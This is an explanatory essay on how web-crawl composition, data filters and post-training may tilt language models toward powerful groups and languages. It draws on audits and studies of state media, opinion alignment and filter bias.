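# How unrepresentative and censored training data carry existing power into AI models

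## How text becomes a model, and the argument to be tested

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. Some people write far more of the text than others, and governments delete some of it and supply some of it. The companies that build models discard much of it, then hire people to judge what the models produce. Researchers in politics and computer science have asked whether models therefore pass on the advantages of those who already hold power, perhaps without anyone planning it.

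An AI assistant's answers about Taiwan show the kind of behaviour that prompts the worry. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested Vibe, the assistant of the French company Mistral. Lin and Blachez asked Vibe whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te, a story NewsGuard classes as a provably false pro-China claim. Vibe replied in English that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of such a petition, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

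The audit tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims. In reply to ordinary prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Each chatbot answered only twenty of these prompts per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10 per cent in English to 25 per cent in Mandarin is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated the claims more often in English than in Mandarin.

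The mention of Xinhua suggests that Vibe fetched an article when it was asked the question, which involves no training, so the Mandarin text its model learned from may not explain the answer. Lin and Blachez tested finished products through their public interfaces, so their results don't separate the effects of training from those of live search. Even without search, several stages of a model's construction could produce a gap between two languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that languages differ in the volume and framing of their text and in the supervision models receive after their initial training.

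### From web page to assistant

A model's corpus is the text it learns from. Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* study of how state-controlled news reaches AI models, reports that the archive held text from over 250 billion pages by February 2024, after 17 years of collecting. Each month the archive's operators draw a roughly random sample of addresses from a much larger database, and a program tries to fetch those pages without following links to others. The operators built the database over about a decade from the addresses of a defunct search engine, Blekko, and from site maps and crawls of known domains.

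So other people decide what can be included before any AI company is involved. A page can't be selected if its address never entered the database. Publishers also affect the selection, since a newspaper with a paywall largely keeps itself out, while a ministry that posts its statements for free stays in. AI companies then add other material, such as books and computer code, and mostly keep the makeup of their training data secret.

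Raw web pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages. Developers clean them with filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which documents stay in the corpus. They often filter text that another team has already filtered. CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 167 languages, combines two collections that other teams had already extracted from Common Crawl. Its developers then cleaned and de-duplicated the combined text, so each remaining page has passed at least two teams' filters.

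Some of these choices seem routine but change how much each text counts. If five hundred sites reprint a news agency report and the developer removes copies, the report counts once. If each site has changed the headline and a few sentences, a crude filter may miss the copies, and the report then counts five hundred times. Developers also decide how heavily to weight each source, so a model may be trained on an encyclopaedia several times and a forum once.

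Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in otherwise identical surroundings, and one word follows it 900 times and another 100 times. The loss is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of which word makes the statement true.

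Different continuations rarely follow identical text, though. A model takes account of thousands of preceding tokens, so it can learn that one continuation goes with party newspapers and another with dissidents' blogs. The language of a question is also a cue to which continuation fits. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document in almost any voice but does not reliably answer questions.

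Post-training, the name for all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. Part of it is imitation: people, or other models, write example answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. Another part uses preference ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

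1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If raters choose A three times out of four, the gap between the scores settles at about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Developers then train the assistant towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

An answer that raters prefer three to one can become the answer users see nearly every time, because training pushes towards the higher score and does not try to preserve the split. The penalty, by contrast, keeps the assistant close to what it learned in pretraining where the ratings barely cover a subject or a language. Many decisions at this stage affect what counts as a good answer: who the raters are, which languages they read, what they should reward under the company's guidelines, and which requests the model should refuse to answer.

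The company makes its last decisions when the model is in use. It places standing instructions ahead of the user's question, may run separate classifiers that block certain requests or answers, and often lets the assistant search the web. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and also blacklists untrustworthy domains during conversations. Either measure can fail without the other. Vibe offered Xinhua as a source in Mandarin, so the blacklist evidently did not block it there.

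### Representative of whom

The common complaint that training data are "unrepresentative" is incomplete unless the population is specified. A corpus is representative of a population, for a given division into groups, when each group's share of the corpus equals its share of the population. Waight and colleagues report that the Common Crawl Foundation wants its crawls to be as representative as possible of the web, which is a population of pages rather than people.

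A hypothetical country has ten million citizens, six million in towns and four million in the countryside. Four million of the townspeople and one million of the country people use the web. If every user writes the same amount and a corpus includes all of it, the corpus is 80 per cent urban, which matches the country's web users. But only 60 per cent of its citizens are urban, so the countryside supplies 20 per cent of the text, half its share of the population. If another ten million people across the border speak the same language and the crawl missed their pages, the corpus also leaves out all of them, and they are half of the language's speakers.

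The assumption that all web users write the same amount is unrealistic. A few users write most of what is online, and some online text comes from offices and machines, so a real corpus will probably fail to represent even web users accurately.

A corpus that matches the population isn't always desirable either. If it mirrored a country's citizens perfectly, it would contain their common mistakes in proportion, and a minority of one per cent would get only one per cent of the text, perhaps too little for a model to learn that minority's language well. Asking for more of that minority's writing means asking for a corpus that deliberately departs from the population. That may be a good request, but it needs a reason other than representativeness.

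### Missing text, distorted text, skewed judgements

"Biased data" covers at least three faults, and the Taiwanese petition could involve any of them. Text may be missing. Lin and Blachez think it likely that few outlets abroad carry local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate what chatbots find on the subject. Text may also be distorted, as when many sites repeat the story of a petition that never existed. Finally, the labels may be skewed. Labels are judgements people attach to text, such as "toxic" or "better answer", that a model learns to reproduce. For instance, raters who believed the petition story might mark "yes" as the better answer.

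Each of these problems needs a different remedy. More text from Taiwan would help with a gap in coverage, but it would only dilute a false story, which someone has to find and remove or outweigh. Neither step fixes a rater's preferences, because a reward model trained on them would still score the wrong answer higher even if the corpus were flawless.

Missing and distorted text are easy to confuse because they can leave the same proportions behind. Say a corpus has 100 documents about a government, 50 critical and 50 favourable. If a censor removes 40 of the critical ones, 10 out of 60 remain critical, or one in six. If the government publishes 200 more favourable documents instead, 50 out of 300 are critical, which is again one in six. A model that learned nothing but overall frequencies would come out the same in both cases. Real models learn more than that, and in the flooded corpus all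 fifty critical documents are still there, with whatever facts they contain, for a suitably worded question to bring out. Forty of them are simply gone from the censored one. (Censorship is also cheaper in this example, at 40 deletions against 200 new documents.)

Skewed judgements can also cause text to go missing. Filters that remove toxic pages are usually trained on labelled examples. If the labellers marked a group's ordinary speech as toxic, the filter will delete that group's writing. Someone who inspects only the finished corpus may then conclude that the group never wrote much.

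### Four premises

The claim that training data carry existing power into AI models consists of four linked claims. "The powerful" here means governments, rich countries, large institutions and dominant social or language groups.

1. **The data tilt towards the powerful.** The text and labels that models learn from contain more of what these groups write, or treat them more kindly, than a corpus matched to some reasonable population would.
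2. **Training passes the tilt on.** A model that learns from such material produces answers that lean the same way.
3. **Post-training leaves it in place.** The lean survives the example answers and preference ratings that turn a base model into an assistant. Survival of this kind is persistence.
4. **The outputs add to existing power.** People read the answers, and those who already hold power end up in a stronger position than they would otherwise have had.

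All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, one of Waight's co-authors, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that their work is not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind.

A chain of premises like this is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain only about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power). The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the first by counting documents, if they have access to the corpus. They can test the second and third by changing what a model learns and comparing the results, but they have to study people to test the fourth.

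Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first could fail because the data might favor people other than the powerful. Those who write most online include programmers, fans, campaigners and angry opponents of whoever is in office, and where the press is free, much political news is criticism of the government. There are also several kinds of power, so English-language text could take American assumptions for granted while harshly criticizing American presidents. The second premise could fail because a model that has learned to tell a ministry's press release from an opponent's blog has learned both, so the wording of a question may affect the answer more than which of the two is more common in the training data.

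Post-training could remove a slant, remove it only in the languages that the raters read, or add a new one. If it added one, assistants might well favour the powerful and the argument's conclusion would be true, but the original text would not be the reason, and cleaning that text would change little.

The fourth premise is the furthest from anything one can measure inside a model. Entrenchment means that those who hold power become harder to displace or contest, and a biased assistant does not necessarily contribute to it. A slanted answer does not help a government if users ignore it, distrust it or look elsewhere. The effect also depends on what users would have read instead. In a country where every newspaper prints the official line, an assistant that repeats it half the time might make the government's position less secure.

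## Languages, countries and groups missing from the source text

The first premise, that the data over-represent the powerful, is easiest to check for languages, because a program can identify a page's language without knowing who wrote it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of the tests that rank AI models, gives shares of internet users, estimated from figures from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union.

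| Language | Speakers | Internet users | Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 25.9% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Chinese and Arabic each have a larger share of internet users than of speakers, so lack of access can't explain why Common Crawl has so few pages in these languages. Much of what their speakers write online is probably in apps and on social networks that require a login.

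Some languages with relatively few speakers are also well represented online for their size. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists page shares from a 2026 web crawl. Czech, with 10 million speakers, has 1.15 per cent of the pages, slightly more than Indonesian, which has 200 million speakers. Basque and Tamil each have 0.049 per cent, though Basque has 750,000 speakers and Tamil has 85 million. Czech has about four times as many pages per speaker as English, if second-language English speakers are counted. Wealth and a long-established local web seem to affect a group's representation at least as much as speaking English does.

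These counts are rough. Language-identification software tends to miss pages in some scripts, such as those used for Khmer and Tigrinya. People also write in languages other than their own. The web in the Philippines, for example, is mostly in English, so Tagalog's 0.010 per cent share understates how much Filipinos publish.

Nobody knows who wrote most of these pages, and some have no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI-written or AI-edited text was 12.7 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on bilingual ones in August 2026, up from 2.2 points in February 2023. AI detectors are more accurate in some languages than in others, but AI-generated text now evidently accounts for part of English's lead over other languages.

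Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have repeatedly found that most of the site's editors are men. Wikipedia's companion database, Wikidata, stores facts about people in many languages, which makes gaps between languages easy to see. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that every person in a sample of entries had a name recorded in English, while 18.2 per cent had one in Hindi and 5.1 per cent in Swahili.

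### What a thin share does to a language

The most direct harm is to people who use the language. Burkert and colleagues, who work for a company that supplies AI training data, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into other languages and back, then checked how much of the meaning survived. Quality rose with the logarithm of a language's page share, with a correlation of 0.86, so a tenfold increase from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent counts as much as one from 1 to 10 per cent. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the big laboratories also do more post-training work on the larger languages. The penalty for small languages has been shrinking with successive models.

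Developers can correct part of the imbalance. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers had 397 billion tokens of English and under 10 billion of Latvian. They repeated the smaller languages' text up to two and a half times, and gave languages equal weight at the beginning and end of training. In some of the smaller languages, the model's output contained up to ten times fewer linguistic errors than that of Google's Gemma 2, an open model of similar size. Repeating text can help a model learn a language's grammar, but it can't add facts that the text doesn't contain. On tests of factual knowledge, the model only matched its rivals.

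### Why the majority's answer wins

A group can also disappear from answers in a language that the model writes well. Suppose two groups describe the same custom differently, 90 per cent of the texts about it come from the larger group, and the prompt doesn't indicate which group the user belongs to. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training data, so the model learns to give the larger group's description a probability of 0.9 and the smaller group's a probability of 0.1.

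The answers users see depend on how the system chooses from those probabilities. If it always takes the most likely answer, the split becomes 100 to 0. Many systems instead draw answers at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. They raise each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the 90/10 split unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared, giving 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to a split of about 99 to 1.

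Even if the corpus were representative, with the larger group making up 60 per cent of both the population and the text, a model that always chose the likeliest answer would leave out the other 40 per cent's answers. Under-representation does the most harm when it makes a majority of the population a minority in the text.

A cue in the prompt can make the model more likely to give the smaller group's description. Suppose the smaller group wrote 10 per cent of the text and the larger group wrote 90 per cent, and the user uses an expression found in 45 per cent of the smaller group's texts and 5 per cent of the larger group's. The two descriptions should then be equally likely, because 0.1 × 0.45 equals 0.9 × 0.05. If the smaller group had written only 1 per cent of the text, the same cue would raise the probability of its description to just 8 per cent.

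### Whose opinions models match

Researchers can check this by putting an opinion survey's multiple-choice questions to a model and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread among the people who took the survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The paper's score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and is lower the further a model's answers lie from people's along the scale of options.

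"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared the views expressed by nine language models with those of the American public. On most topics, the two were about as far apart as Democrats and Republicans are on climate change. All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Americans over 65 are hardly powerless, so a poor match doesn't by itself show that a group lacks power.

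The political results are evidence against blaming web text for a model's liberal lean. OpenAI's base model davinci fitted very conservative and very liberal Americans almost equally well, scoring 0.772 and 0.768 respectively. Its later text-davinci-003, which had further training on human feedback, fitted both groups worse, especially conservatives, with scores of 0.661 and 0.711. The two models differ in more than the feedback, but only the one with post-training leans liberal.

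GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, showed a similar lean. When *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the test, the model scored 0.709 with Democrats, 0.662 with Republicans and 0.688 with the public as a whole. The gap between the two parties' scores was much smaller than the model's distance from either party. According to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), studies that look only at each group's most common answer can make such divisions seem larger. They would count two groups that split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55 as opposites.

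The sharpening in the calculation above also appears in experiments. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 59 Pew questions about the economy as interviewees, both before and after post-training. They measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's spread to match the public's. For the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, this was 27 per cent before post-training and 43 per cent after. The post-trained models kept giving nearly the same answer even at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied.

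The base models weren't especially good either, since an even spread over the four options would also have been 27 per cent off. They did clearly better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses.

Grief-Albert and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the public's answers instead of giving one person's. This time the post-trained Olmo did better than its base version, with an error of 19 per cent against 22, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 14 per cent. A post-trained model can evidently estimate that a third of people disagree and still never give their view when it answers as a member of the public.

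Newer models have not solved this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played 640 members of the Korean public and answered eight questions. The share of personas giving each answer differed from the real share by an average of 31 percentage points, about the same error as the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Among American personas, 97 to 100 per cent gave the same answer on three of five questions.

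### Countries that drop out

Early results for different countries matched the amount of text available from each fairly closely. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues asked a model built by Anthropic 2,556 questions from international surveys (*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, 2023). Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian didn't bring its answers closer to Russian opinion.

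One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, though 83 per cent of people in Russia chose it. Americans were the public whose answers the model matched best, but 41 per cent of them also chose a strong economy, so the model left out a large part of that public too.

The text may not be the only cause, because although the model learned mostly from English, most of the people who rated its answers were also North American. But Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on those ratings made little difference to whose opinions the model matched. This suggests that the ratings were not a major cause, and perhaps that the text was.

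A model's answers also do not necessarily match public opinion in the country where it was built. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion worst in Jordan, Libya, Egypt, Bangladesh, Myanmar and China itself.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked at advice instead of survey answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Other AI models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and in Nigeria it was 1.85 points more. For Japan it was 0.43 points *less* individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training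 text. Another possible explanation is that the models gave everyone much the same advice, which would produce both gaps because Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the least. The comparison is also uncertain because it treats an AI judge's rating of advice as equivalent to a rescaled survey average.

Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's answers closer to the views of people there, as the calculation would predict. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned towards Western European values by default, and a cultural cue in the prompt improved the match with local values for over 70 per cent of countries. But a cue can also make a model exaggerate a country's views. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally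 unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent, whereas about 31 per cent of Russians choose that answer.

Recent models are better at answering questions about different countries' values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two others place 40 countries' values accurately but are poor at tracing how those values have changed. Present-day opinion in most countries is evidently somewhere in the training text, but the user has to ask for it.

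Models can also leave countries out of text that has nothing to do with opinions. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel et al., 2023) compared the probability that models give each country when completing phrases such as "I live in" with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Several models gave some countries a probability far below their share. The most underestimated countries tended to be those that the training text rarely mentioned, so the models' omissions followed the text even within English. It is harder to measure how much text comes from each country than how often text mentions it. Common Crawl can assign a page to a continent when its address has a national ending, but not when it ends in .com.

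### Publishers that leave

Until recently, these gaps came mostly from who wrote for the open web and what crawlers happened to find. Now some publishers are blocking crawlers from text that used to be available to them. Publishers can list the pages crawlers should skip in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Common Crawl does.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, found that within about a year, site owners had fully closed off roughly 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a widely used corpus taken from Common Crawl. Among the most actively maintained sources, the figure was over 28 per cent.

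Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open corpus also made from Common Crawl. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English crawls from late 2024 on, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less, so the controlled outlets' share of the remaining pages rose.

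Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that opt-outs caused the fall. This is plausible because a news organisation that depends on visitors can lose them when a chatbot answers in its place, whereas a government paper exists to spread its message and so has good reason not to opt out. Commercial newspapers, which are not in this count, have even more to lose than public broadcasters.

The effect on a finished model could be smaller than the fall suggests. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025. Some publishers that block crawlers sell their archives to AI companies, though this is easier for a large English-language newspaper than for a small newspaper in Nepal. Blocking stops only new visits, and copies from earlier crawls usually remain. The loss should therefore be worst for recent events, for which the training data would include the official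 account but fewer others.

### People who would rather stay out

Common Crawl also treats absence from the data as a loss. According to *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), its aim of matching the open web extends to "Language, Community, and Culture". It asks speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of sites in their language, which it then tries to crawl. But it also holds that languages and what people write in them "belong in the end to their respective linguistic communities". These two aims can conflict, because any speaker can submit an address and any site owner can block the crawler, but a community has no way to refuse as a group.

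A community might have good reasons to keep its writing out of training data. A model that works well in a persecuted minority's language can translate for families who speak it, but it can also help the police sort their messages. Other communities may object to outsiders profiting from stories or religious texts they never meant to share.

If a group keeps its members' writing out of training data, though, outsiders' descriptions of the group remain, and so does whatever a government publishes in its language. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and that more than half of those come from government-controlled outlets. If everyone else who writes in Uyghur withdrew half of their pages, the state media share would rise to about 30 per cent, and a model trained on the remaining pages would be worse at Uyghur.

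A community could keep its text off the open web and use it to adapt a model that it runs itself. This would give its members a working tool without giving everyone the text, but it would not change how other people's assistants describe them. For such a group, a higher share of Common Crawl could improve those descriptions but would also make more of its text available to outsiders. Its low share today may partly be its own choice.

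## Filters that decide which text is kept

Developers filter the text that a crawler collects and discard most of it. Google researchers made the corpus C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that they started with 1.1 billion pages in English and kept 365 million, which contained about a ninth of the original text by token count.

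Some of C4's rules are meant to remove obvious waste, such as placeholder text and pages with fewer than five sentences. Other filters depend on somebody's opinion about which words are indecent, which writing is good or which remarks are offensive. The developer turns that opinion into a rule by choosing a list of words or a set of examples, and a program applies the rule to millions of pages without anyone reading them.

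### Forbidden words

The simplest of these filters is a blocklist, which deletes any page containing a listed word. C4's developers used a public one, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which consists largely of sexual terms. The filter ignores context, so it can delete sex education along with pornography. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31 per cent of the deleted documents were largely sexual, and that among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed.

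The blocklist is more likely to remove long pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 4,000-word page has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰). C4's data is consistent with this. The blocklist removed 7.6 per cent of the pages that had passed the other filters but 21 per cent of the tokens, so the average deleted page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed.

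### Writing that resembles "good" writing

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish a collection of text they consider good from random web pages. The classifier then scores every page in the crawl, and the developers drop pages with low scores or keep them less often. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI's collection included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

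Suppose the developer trains the classifier on equal amounts of both kinds of text. An ideal classifier would then give a certain type of page the score

*g* / (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is that type's share of the good collection and *w* is its share of the web. If pages about house repairs are 1 per cent of the good collection and 4 per cent of the web, they score 0.2. Whether a page is accurate or well written doesn't enter into it. The judgement comes from Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters, who were not choosing training data.

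Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a copy of GPT-3's filter on American high-school newspapers. The copy was more likely to rate writing as high quality if the school was in a richer, better-educated or more urban area. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, some for quality and some for identifying English, on 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves.

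Discarding the tenth of pages that the GPT-3-style filter scored lowest removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone scored pages by sopranos and conductors higher than pages by wedding planners and dental assistants. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all the quality classifiers, though the relationship was weak. A page's topic usually mattered more than who owned it.

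Other results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even on the same topic. The rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant link between a country's GDP and its pages' scores. These filters seem to favour the kinds of work that encyclopaedias and newspapers cover, which often bring prestige but not always money or political power.

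The filters that only identify English have a clearer geographical slant. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and in others the program misclassified product or place names as a foreign language. All the language filters scored Asian pages lowest, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic.

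Developers of image models use a similar filter. In DataComp, a benchmark for building collections of captioned pictures, OpenAI's CLIP model scores how well each caption matches its picture, and the filter keeps the top 30 per cent. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found that captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text. They also checked about 11,000 pictures showing a single face. Faces that Amazon's software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42 per cent before filtering and by 64 per cent afterwards. These figures are approximate because software that guesses gender from a face makes mistakes.

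### Remarks that raters find offensive

To build a toxicity classifier, a company shows people online comments and asks whether each is toxic. A model trained to predict their answers also learns any prejudice in them. The developer then removes pages that score above a threshold it chooses.

Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so a strict threshold removes much text that is probably harmless. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied Perspective to C4. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85 per cent of the documents, while a threshold of 0.05, which removes anything with more than a one-in-twenty chance of being toxic, kept 22 per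 cent.

The three kinds of filter differ greatly in how much they remove and whom they affect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl sentences that name people listed in Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

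| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
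| Likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed text mentioning women more often than text mentioning men. The quality classifiers removed text mentioning men more often, and removed far more text overall. Some of the removal of text about women was intended, since the word lists and toxicity classifiers are meant to filter out sexual content, and the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors. C4's rule would remove more than the table shows, because it deletes the whole page, whereas Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted only the sentence.

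Quality classifiers are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85 per cent of all sentences but about 90 per cent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based one kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the flagged ones.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering harmful text in those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so outsiders can't tell which groups those companies' filters affect.

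### African American Language

Researchers have studied the effect of filters most closely for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for African American Language in 12 open corpora. The share of documents containing it ranged from 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18 per cent in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered.

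Many speakers of African American Language write in mainstream English online, so even an unfiltered corpus would probably contain a smaller share of it than American speech does. Comparing a corpus before and after filtering therefore gives a better idea of what filters do. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages in FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of African American Language is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. C4's blocklist removed 37 per cent of documents in African American Language, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604, but only 7.6 per cent of all documents.

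These counts depend on a classifier that is often wrong. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts it had picked from C4. They recognised features of African American Language in 45 per cent of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the texts in which they recognised none were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could be less than half of those reported, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples. A separate program that looks for grammatical features did confirm the blocklist's effect, as every feature it checked became rarer.

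The native speakers also judged the texts left in C4 after filtering. They thought 51 per cent of those with recognisable features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12 per cent of the documents the classifier picked overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The native speakers judged that 29 per cent of the texts were inappropriate for a model to produce and that 25 per cent reinforced stereotypes, but they barely agreed with one another on either question. Some of the inappropriate texts escaped the blocklist because their authors had misspelled a listed word or replaced some letters with asterisks.

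Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to the mainstream English associated with white Americans. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the test used pages that the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to contain African American Language. In C4, fewer than a third of such pages had recognisable features of it, so the filters may have been correctly marking down lists of search terms.

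A second test used real conversations, lyrics and tweets, but included no mainstream English for comparison. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. But transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce online, so a filter that scores them highly has few to keep.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers while an assistant is in use. They ran them on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged, grouped by the people they mention.

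| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| Abuse classifier (HateBERT) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

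C4's word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but the other three filters didn't. It would be a mistake to conclude that the word list deletes three-quarters of what the web has to say about transgender people. Stranisci and colleagues describe these as rates among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent of mentions. (The description can't be quite right either, because the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77 per cent, and they should come to at least 100.)

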